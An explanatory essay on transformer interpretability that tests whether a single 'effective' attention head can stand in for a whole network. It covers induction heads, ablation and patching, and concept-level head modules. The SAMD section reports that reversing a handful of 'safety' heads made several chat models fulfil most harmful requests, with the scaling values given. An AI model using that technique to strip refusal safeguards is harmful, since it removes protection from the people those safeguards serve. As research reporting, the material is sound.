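# Where transformers process concepts, and whether one effective attention head can stand for the whole network

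## The claim and the parts of a transformer it concerns

ChatGPT and similar language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers and give a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied example, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has multiple attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each word separately. Nobody can follow all these computations at once in a large model, so researchers look for simpler stand-ins.

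In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, replace all the heads and layers with a single imagined attention head, an "effective head". They use it to predict how long a model's output stays desirable before it turns undesirable. They had already worked out such a turn for one basic head in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025).

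The 2026 paper justifies letting one head stand for many in a single sentence of its Methods section. The sentence states that the dominant processing of concepts typically takes place "within a few (e.g. final) layers and a few attention heads", and that this motivates "the coarse-graining to an effective head". In physics, coarse-graining means replacing many detailed parts with fewer summary parts that should behave like the originals. The sentence cites two works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzed small models made only of attention heads, with at most two layers, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of heads that continue repeated sequences.

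That sentence contains three claims: that concepts are processed late in the stack, that few heads process them, and that one effective head can therefore represent the network. The wording is loose, since "e.g. final" allows the few layers to be elsewhere, and the sentence doesn't quantify "few" or define a measure for "dominant". Either of the first two claims could also be true without the other. A model might process concepts late but use every head in the last layers, or it might depend on a few heads scattered from the first layer to the last.

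The two physicists have since become more cautious about the single head. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) call it hypothesized and phenomenological, concede its "massive over-simplifications", and treat it as a limiting case of a theory that includes all the layers.

### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel between layers. It does no processing, and whatever one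 layer adds stays there for all later layers to use unless one of them subtracts it.

Johnson and Huo start from the equation for this update. For the token at position $n$ and layer $t$ it reads

$$r_n^{(t)} = r_n^{(t-1)} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}^{(t,h)}\big(\{\mathrm{LN}(r_i^{(t-1)})\}_{i=1,\dots,n}\big) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r_n^{(t-1)})\big)$$

The first term on the right is the old vector, unchanged. The sum adds the output of every head $h$ in the layer, and the last term adds the output of the feed-forward block (MLP, for multilayer perceptron). LN is layer normalization. In the equation, the heads and the feed-forward block have the same input. In GPT-2, the feed-forward block comes after the heads, and its input already includes their output.

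The heads are the only parts that move information between tokens, and each one works in the same way. From the normalized vector $x_i$ of each token it computes three shorter vectors, 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small (12 heads times 64 makes 768), by multiplying with three learned matrices. They are the query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, the key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and the value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, and divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

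$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / 8)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / 8)}$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts this average back to 768 numbers, so the head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream. The queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what is copied and in what form. Each head has one set of weights for each token it updates.

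The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, which typically makes the vector four times as long, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues say these blocks hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they call their lack of progress on them a major weakness of their work.

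Layer normalization keeps a vector's entries in a workable range by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned rescaling. After layer 12, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position only. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

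### Why few and late need not mean one

If a few late heads did most of the processing for some concept, whether one head could replace them would depend on how they are connected. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the routes by which an earlier head can influence a later one. If the earlier head's output enters the later head's values, the pair behaves much like a single unit, whose attention pattern and copying matrix are each the matrix product of those of the two heads. But if the output enters the later head's queries or keys, it changes where the later head attends, and they say this "is not reducible in this way". So even two heads can carry out a two-step procedure that has no one-head equivalent.

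Another difficulty is that the input to the late layers already contains everything the earlier layers have added to the stream, so a model of the last step takes all the previous steps as given. Johnson and Huo feed their formula vectors from the penultimate layer because the formula replaces the final layer with an explicit attention expression. When they used first-layer vectors, the predictions were wrong. In a 12-layer network, their effective head therefore relies on the network to compute the first eleven layers. It also has no counterpart to the feed-forward blocks, because a weighted average cannot in general reproduce their nonlinear step.

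Conversely, a one-head model might predict outputs well even if concepts were spread over the whole network. The gas laws similarly predict pressure from temperature and volume, although every molecule in the container contributes to that pressure. Such a reduction needs either a derivation with a known approximation error or a record of successful predictions, and counting active heads provides neither.

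### What counts as a concept, and how to look for one

"Concept" has no fixed meaning inside a network, so each experiment has to define it as something measurable. One option is a class of outputs. For conversations about the shape of the Earth, Johnson and Huo label neutral content such as "Is it flat?" as A, the desirable answer "Round" as B, the undesirable answer "Flat" as D, and anything else as C. The other common option is a position or direction in the space of residual-stream vectors. Johnson and Huo run six B-type and six D-type phrases through the model and average the penultimate-layer vectors of each set. The dot product of any other vector with the difference D minus B then shows whether that vector leans toward D or B. This measures a direction fixed in advance at one chosen layer and does not establish that the layer produced it.

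Probing tests whether a layer's vectors contain a given kind of information. An experimenter collects the vectors at one layer for many texts, labels the texts, and trains a small classifier to recover the labels from the vectors. High accuracy means the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that later steps may not use it, and that low accuracy may only mean the classifier was too simple. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered parse trees and factual associations from the residual stream, well beyond what the next-token prediction contains.

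Any claim about late layers has to distinguish between a concept being present and the network using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet changing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing vectors from which probes recovered little could flip the prediction. Language models may differ, but when a concept is easy to read in a late layer, the network may have used it some layers earlier.

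Ablation tests whether a part of a network is needed by switching it off. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the paper measures the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averages 3.56 over such sentences. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts depend on its average value, so Wang and colleagues replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. A small drop after ablation does not prove that a part was unused. When they removed the three heads that normally supply the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

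*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of sentence and found a stranger result. Knocking out the 26 heads that Wang's team identified as responsible for the task lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads help while the 26 are working but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are knocked out, so a head's importance depends on which other heads are working.

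Activation patching tests whether part of a model carries an effect by copying an internal state from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but with the state at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that state was enough to produce the change in this context. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

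Patching can run in either direction, and the two directions can give very different results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that raises the logit difference by 2.58 when they insert its normal output into a run on a sentence with three unrelated names. Inserting its output from that altered sentence into the normal run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29. The two numbers measure different things because the rest of the network is in a different state each time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found the results sensitive to the metric and to the method for corrupting the prompt.

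Because the final stream is a sum, we can multiply a single head's contribution by the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John" to see which name it supports more. This is called direct attribution, and it is approximate because of the last normalization. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole stream at an earlier layer, which shows how the prediction develops. Both techniques measure only what already points towards an output token. A head that acts by changing what a later head does can score zero, which biases direct attribution towards late layers.

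### One prompt, layer by layer

The sentence about Mary and John shows that the answer to "where?" depends heavily on the question. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found groups of heads that pass information to later layers. The table lists the main groups, with layers counted from 1 (the paper counts from 0).

| Layers, out of 12 | Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
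| 1 and 4 | Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repeat |
| 3 and 5 | Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| 6 and 7 | Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went", which gives another signal of the repeat |
| 8 and 9 | S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the last word, "to", and turn later heads away from "John" |
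| 10 and 11 | Name-mover heads | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |

The vector of the token "Mary" contains the name before layer 1 has run, and a probe could recover it there. Between layers 1 and 7, the network computes that "John" occurs twice, which decides the answer. Layers 10 and 11 then read out "Mary" at the last position.

When Wang's team measured direct effects on the output, "only a few heads in the final layers" mattered much, which resembles the claim about late processing. The team then traced what those heads depended on, and found eight backup heads by knocking out the name movers. This brought the total to 26 heads, spread from the first layer to the last. The feed-forward blocks matter too, though the researchers did not work out how. The model still did well when they removed any single block except the first, but it could not do the task when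 they removed every block after the first.

For this prompt, then, the readout happens late but depends on work done in earlier layers. The name-mover heads can attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because earlier heads have already added information about which name occurs twice to the residual stream. A single head applied to the raw tokens would lack that information, since it would compute its query at the last position from only the word "to" and its place in the sentence.

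## Induction heads and why they need two layers

Both works that Johnson and Huo cite for their claim are about induction heads, the type of head that appeared in layers 6 and 7 of the circuit for Mary and John. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, so continuing the sequence takes more than one head, though only a few.

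### How two heads complete a pattern

Olsson and colleagues used the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel as a test text. It opens with "Mr and Mrs Dursley", and "Mrs" occurs again several sentences later. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into more than one token, starting with "D", so here A is "Mrs" and B is "D". A model with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks completes the pattern in three steps.

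1. In layer 1, a previous-token head updates the vector of "D". It attends to the token just before, "Mrs", and adds a copy of that token's information to the residual stream at "D". The vector at "D" now contains both the token itself and the token before it.
2. In layer 2, the induction head updates the second "Mrs". Its query comes from "Mrs". Its key matrix reads the part of each vector where the previous-token head stored the preceding token, so the key at "D" matches the query and the head attends to "D".
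3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy "D" to the second "Mrs", which raises the logit of "D" as the next token.

A short calculation shows what the first layer contributes. Let $e_j$ be the starting vector of token $j$, and let $W_{OV}$ be the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. If that head attends only to the preceding token, then after layer 1 the vector at position $j$ is $e_j + W_{OV}\,e_{j-1}$. Leaving out scaling, normalization and any change to the query, the induction head's score for attending from token $i$ to token $j$ is

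$$s_{ij} = (W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K e_j) + (W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K W_{OV}\, e_{j-1})$$

The first term compares the current token with token $j$, and the second compares it with the token before $j$. Induction needs the second term to be large when $e_i$ and $e_{j-1}$ are the same token. A head in layer 1 has only the first term, so its key at "D" would be the same after "Mr" as after "Mrs". It could attend to the earlier "Mrs", but then it would copy "Mrs" instead of the token after it.

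Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the account by replacing the attention scores in small two-layer models with idealized ones. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the difference in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The three steps therefore describe the previous-token head well and the induction head less accurately.

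Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position. The later head then shifts that position forward by one to find the token to copy. This version also needs two heads in sequence.

### Composition and virtual heads

Elhage and colleagues call it composition when a later head uses an earlier head's output. Key composition changes which tokens match a query, as in the example above. Query composition changes what the current token matches, as in GPT-2's position mechanism. In value composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved.

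"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also describes what a model can do without composition. A one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of which tokens tend to follow which, plus a large set of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the probability of a third. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also wrongly promote "keep … in bay", because one matrix product determines where the head attends and a separate one determines how the attended token affects the prediction. In the paper's one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied tokens to places where those tokens were already plausible.

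Value composition is the most favorable case for anyone who wants to replace several heads with one. If head 1 copies from the preceding token and head 2 does the same one layer later, together they copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, and the two products that define it are

$$A^{(2,1)} = A^{(2)}A^{(1)}, \qquad W_{OV}^{(2,1)} = W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$$

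The number of virtual heads grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each, which makes 9,504 two-head virtual heads, not counting longer chains. The two heads also don't fully merge into one. The formula takes both attention patterns as given, and one head cannot in general compute the product of two softmax patterns from its own queries and keys.

Virtual heads mattered little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied. The researchers recorded all the attention patterns, then ran the model repeatedly with those patterns fixed while limiting how many heads information could pass through in sequence. Allowing paths through two heads lowered the loss only slightly. Fixing the patterns preserved the effects of key composition, which the induction heads depended on. So in one of the two works behind the effective head, the kind of composition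 that merges into a single unit mattered much less than key composition, which doesn't merge. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

One diagram in this analysis was later corrected because a software bug had hidden some of the composition between heads. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head remained, but the circuit was less sparse than the original diagram suggested.

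### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues asked in 2022 whether induction heads explain a much broader ability, in-context learning. They defined it as the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on, and measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They followed 34 models through training. The small ones had 1 to 6 layers with 12 heads per layer, and only some had feed-forward blocks. The full-scale series ranged from a 4-layer model with 13 million parameters to a 40-layer model with 13 billion.

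Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion for the small models, according to the paper's technical details). Before the change, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, so the probability the model gave the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. They never formed in one-layer models, which also never developed much in-context learning.

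In the Harry Potter paragraph, the models became much better during the transition at completing later occurrences of "Dursleys". They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared would produce this pattern.

To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, each head's key for a token is a learned mixture of that token's key and the preceding token's key:

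$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. What an ordinary one-layer model lacks, then, is information about the preceding token in its keys. A second layer is the standard way to supply it, but any other source would do.

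Ablation gave the strongest evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. For most of the other heads, removal raised the in-context learning score. The researchers' explanation is that the damaged models were worse at ordinary prediction, so the context could contribute more.

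They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each during training, compared with 200 for the small ones. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
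| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The rival explanation Olsson and colleagues took most seriously is that models learn to compose heads in general at this point in training. Induction heads would then be one of several resulting mechanisms, and in large models the others might together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. This would also be a problem for a one-head model, since it would mean more heads interacting.

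A recent theory explains why the change is so sudden. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analyzed the first half of the circuit, the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. They gave a single attention layer the task of outputting, at each position, the token before it. Then they derived how probable each attention pattern is, given the training data and the random starting weights. The pattern is a matrix with one row and one column for each of the $L$ positions, and they reduced it to a mixture of two simple patterns:

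$$G_{ab} = \frac{u}{L} + \frac{v}{\sqrt L}\,\delta_{b,\,a-1}$$

Here $G_{ab}$ is the attention from position $a$ to position $b$, and $\delta_{b,\,a-1}$ is 1 if $b$ comes immediately before $a$ and 0 otherwise. The weight on equal attention to every position is $u$, and the weight on attention to the preceding token only is $v$. With softmax attention, the more probable of the two solutions switches abruptly as the training data grow, at about 300 sequences in Lavie and colleagues' example, and the loss drops sharply. Physicists call this a first-order transition, such as melting ice. When they replaced the softmax with a linear function, equal attention appeared first and the copying pattern then developed gradually. They confirmed the transition by sampling from the derived distribution and by training networks normally.

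Lavie and colleagues also derive a coarse-graining in which two numbers replace a whole matrix. They state the conditions for this, which include a very wide network, long sequences and a task with a strong symmetry. But the two numbers describe one head in one layer. The derivation does not merge heads, and it covers only the step an induction head needs from the layer below.

### Which layers, and whether they handle concepts

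Neither of the works that Johnson and Huo cite shows that the final layers dominate. In the 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues describe a head in layer 21 that copies text literally and a head in layer 7 that helps to translate between English, French and German. For a third head, which recognizes categories, their table gives layer 8 but their text gives layer 26. Tom Lieberum applied their criterion to publicly available models and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. His examples are in layer 21 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and layer 12 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo 2.7B.

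The two-layer models come closer to the claim, since their second layer is also their last. Elhage and colleagues broke down the heads' direct contributions by layer and concluded that analysis should focus mostly on the second layer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a two-layer model to 99.99% accuracy on an in-context learning task. Removing everything that the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output lowered accuracy only to 99.98%.

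The experimenters had fixed the second layer's attention patterns and values at what they were with the first layer working. The result therefore shows that the first layer affects the answer almost entirely through the second. Although the second layer appears almost completely dominant, the result gives no reason to think that it could work without the first.

The evidence about concepts is more limited. Elhage and colleagues dealt with tokens. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by how they copy random tokens, then found that some of these heads also do something more abstract. They tested one such head, which matches categories, on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of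 the correct category, and it often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to a different category.

This is a kind of concept processing, since "June lion" and "March fish" share a category but no tokens. Olsson and colleagues give only a handful of examples, which they present as making a broader role plausible. They suggest that such heads may apply the usual matching rule to vectors that earlier layers have made abstract, for instance by giving an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors. The head would then be matching concepts built by those earlier layers. The translation head often attends to the right word without directly raising the logit of the translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

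*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words by their meaning, alongside heads that copy token by token. This is closer to what Johnson and Huo need than either work they cite, because the concept-level heads move meanings between positions. But a modeler would then have two routes to represent, and a single head has only one attention pattern at each step, so it cannot in general attend to one place for the literal token and another for the meaning.

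### How large a one-layer model would have to be

Olsson and colleagues explained why an ordinary head can't perform induction in one layer, and their one-layer models never learned to. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a more general limit. Their task asks for the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one, or a blank if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, works with vectors of $m$ numbers and needs $p$ bits of precision. If it solves this task for every input of length $n$, then

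$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

so the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. The theorem allows the queries, keys and values to be any functions of a token and its position, and the final step at each position to be any function at all. A feed-forward block of any size after the heads therefore makes no difference to the bound.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and must name the bit in that place. Only Alice may send anything, and she doesn't know Bob's number. She has to send at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message and Bob would sometimes be wrong.

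Now let them build an input for the transformer. Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits, and a question mark comes at the end. All of Bob's symbols are 0 except the one before the bit he wants, which is another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. The earlier question mark has a 1 after it, so a model that performs induction outputs 1 at the end, and that is the bit Bob wanted.

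To work out that output, Bob needs to know what each head adds at the last position. This is a weighted average over all the tokens, and the query comes from the final question mark, which both of them know. Alice can therefore average over her own positions without knowing anything about Bob's. For each head she sends that average, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of its total weight, which is one more. Bob combines them with his own part and runs the final step himself. If each number takes a fixed multiple of $p$ bits, the whole message is at most $C\,h\,m\,p$ bits long for some constant $C$. It also has to contain at least $k$ bits, and the input has $n = 2k+1$ tokens, so

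$$h\,m\,p \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The argument works because a single layer has to compress everything about the earlier tokens into a few averages before the final step can use it. A one-layer model with enough room could still solve the task by storing the entire text in those averages and having the output function search it.

The bound matters most for long inputs. As a rough illustration, if each head's values have 64 numbers and each number in the message gets 64 bits, one head transmits 65 × 64 = 4,160 bits, which is too few for inputs longer than about 8,300 tokens. An input of a million tokens would need at least 120 such heads. These figures assume a vocabulary of three symbols. With a larger vocabulary, each of Alice's places can hold more than one bit, so the minimum number of heads rises.

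Two layers can do the task with a constant number of heads and constant vector length, while the precision grows only with the logarithm of $n$. This is why Sanford and colleagues call the one-layer requirement exponentially larger. They cite a two-layer construction with one head in each layer by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, who also found it hard to train one-layer models on the task. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for the basic induction head, even without feed-forward blocks. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

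*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of transformer constructions, notes that small one-layer models also cannot recognize Dyck languages, the sets of correctly nested brackets. Tasks that chain several lookups together need even more layers. If each lookup uses the answer to the previous one, the number of layers needed for $k$ lookups is thought to grow with the logarithm of $k$, though the proof depends on an unproven conjecture.

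### Whether the bound applies to an effective head

The lower bound doesn't rule out Johnson and Huo's effective head, because the theorem is about heads that receive raw tokens and theirs receives vectors from the penultimate layer. In the Dursley example, a single layer-2 head finds the right token because the layer below has already written "Mrs" into the vector at "D". The smeared-key models likewise needed only one layer once their keys contained the missing information. But this doesn't support replacing the whole stack with one head, because the lower layers have already done the step that a small one-layer model cannot perform.

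It also matters whether the vectors come from the conversation itself. Johnson and Huo represent desirable and undesirable content by averages over separate phrases. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the shape of the Earth, gets the answer "Flat", and later repeats the question word for word. Induction heads would promote "Flat" because it followed those words last time. An average vector for undesirable content, taken from phrases outside the conversation, doesn't record which words followed which within it. A model built from such averages could still predict "Flat", but only from the general similarity between the vectors, and it would make the same prediction if the earlier "Flat" had answered a different question.

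## Concepts traced to a handful of attention heads

Induction heads mostly copy tokens, so they are only indirect evidence for a claim about concepts. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) looked for the heads behind particular concepts, from "dog" to the refusal of harmful requests. They report that in networks with 144 to 1,024 heads, 3 to 10 are crucial for each concept they examined. At face value, this confirms the "few attention heads" in Johnson and Huo's sentence.

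### From a concept to a set of heads

Su and colleagues' method, scalable attention module discovery (SAMD), starts from a vector that represents the concept. For the concept of safety, they ran harmful and harmless requests through a model, averaged the residual-stream vectors of each group at one layer and token position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Johnson and Huo's D minus B is a vector of the same kind. Reasoning has no clear opposite, so Su and colleagues averaged the vectors from 100 school math problems without subtracting anything.

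The researchers took ready-made vectors for "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French" from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions have a meaning that people can recognize. They also tested an image classifier, where the concept vector for a label such as "tabby cat" is that label's row in the unembedding matrix.

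The next step compares every head with the concept vector $v$. If $a_{l,h}(p)$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the residual stream on prompt $p$, the head's score is its average cosine similarity with $v$ over a set $\mathcal D$ of prompts that express the concept:

$$S_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal D}\frac{a_{l,h}(p)\cdot v}{\|a_{l,h}(p)\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For each autoencoder concept, $\mathcal D$ had about 100 prompts, each of which activated the concept's direction at more than 80% of its maximum strength. The $K$ heads with the highest scores form the concept's "module".

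To test a module, the researchers multiply the output of its heads by a single number $s$ and leave the rest of the network alone. With $M$ for the module and $m_l$ for the output of the feed-forward block, layer $l$ then computes

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h\notin M} a_{l,h} + s\sum_{h\in M} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Setting $s$ to 0 ablates the heads, a value above 1 strengthens them, and a negative value makes them push the residual stream away from the concept. This amounts to rescaling about 0.1% of the model's weights.

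### What happened when the researchers scaled the heads

Su and colleagues tested the four autoencoder concepts on the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with 8 heads each. When they reversed the five "dog" heads ($s = -1$), the model named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. Reversing the five "San Francisco" heads made it include New York City and London in a list of five cities in California. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by 10,000, the model repeated the concept over and over. Reversing the "French" heads made it answer French questions in English, and they measured this effect over 3,188 questions.

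| Concept | Model | $s$ | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Gemma 2 2B | −1 | Replies in French | 85.35% | 1.66% |
| Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | Math problems solved | 84.61% | 85.44% |
| Reasoning | Gemma 7B | 1.2 | Math problems solved | 54.36% | 56.71% |
| Safety | Llama 2 7B | −1.7 | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.0% | 71.1% |
| Safety | Qwen 7B | −0.7 | Harmful requests fulfilled | 7.0% | 78.0% |
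| Safety | Gemma 7B | −0.8 | Harmful requests fulfilled | 8.2% | 84.3% |

The effects on language and safety are too large to be chance. With an earlier method that removes one direction from the model's weights, Llama 2 fulfilled only 22.6% of harmful requests, although on Qwen that method did slightly better than SAMD. The gains in math are much weaker evidence. Llama answered about 11 more questions correctly out of 1,319, and Su and colleagues chose $s$ by trying a range of values. Scores on tests of common sense and programming rose or fell by less than two points.

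A negative $s$ reverses the heads' contribution instead of just removing it. This shows that the heads can control a concept, but other heads in the model might express the concept well enough without them. Su and colleagues show results across the whole range from −1 to 1, which includes plain removal, only for the image classifier. Their 2025 preprint also has no comparison with reversing the same number of randomly chosen heads. They acknowledge that SAMD is not a causal method and that a module might contain too many or too few heads.

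The modules are in late layers for some concepts and middle layers for others. All five "French" heads are in layer 16 or above, out of 26, and the image classifier's heads are mostly in its final layers. Most of the ten safety heads in Llama 2 are between layers 11 and 18 of 32. Of these concepts, safety most resembles Johnson and Huo's distinction between desirable and undesirable output.

Su and colleagues interpret the late position of the "French" module as support for the idea that multilingual models "think" in English and translate towards the end. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching on word-translation prompts and found that models encode the output language at an earlier layer than the concept to be translated. The two results are compatible if a model encodes the output language early and late heads then use that information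 to produce words in that language. In that case, the "French" module would be late because it helps produce the output, and a search for heads that point towards French would miss the earlier step.

The researchers also compared Gemma 2 2B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Of the 20 heads in the four modules, 19 were the same in both versions, and the exception was in the "yelling" module. The researchers conclude that the model had already learned these concepts in pretraining. They report which heads align with each concept, but not how strongly those heads affect the output in each version.

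### How far the cut-off decides the count

The "3 to 10" in the paper is the range of values that Su and colleagues chose for $K$. They used 5 for the autoencoder concepts and reasoning, 10 for safety, and 3 for image labels. They chose these values after ranking all heads by score. For the four autoencoder concepts, they saw a "stark separation" after the top five heads, which gives a reason for choosing 5. Across all their experiments, though, they claim only that the chosen values "usually" pick out the most significant heads.

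A head that scores much higher than another can still have less influence, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. A head that adds a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 moves the residual stream by 0.5 in the concept's direction. A head that adds a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 moves it by 1, twice as far, even though it ranks well below the first. Many weakly aligned heads can also add up to more than a few strongly aligned ones. If all 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B wrote vectors of length 1, five with a cosine of 0.4 and the other 203 with a cosine of 0.02, the five would contribute 2 in total and the rest about 4.

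Like direct attribution, the score can miss heads that act by changing where later heads attend. Wang's team included such heads in the circuit for Mary and John, which has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. That is a far larger share than in any SAMD module, even though the circuit handles only one type of sentence.

### Function-vector heads

In 2023, groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel independently found that a model can store a task as one vector. When a prompt lists ten words with their opposites and then gives an eleventh, certain heads add vectors that represent the task "give the opposite". Adding those vectors to a run without useful examples makes the model perform the task. Todd's group called these function vectors.

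Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used Todd's method to find the heads responsible in 12 models. They first average a head's output over normal prompts for a task. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar a$ the head's average output, the head's score is the gain in the probability of $y$:

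$$S_{FV}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

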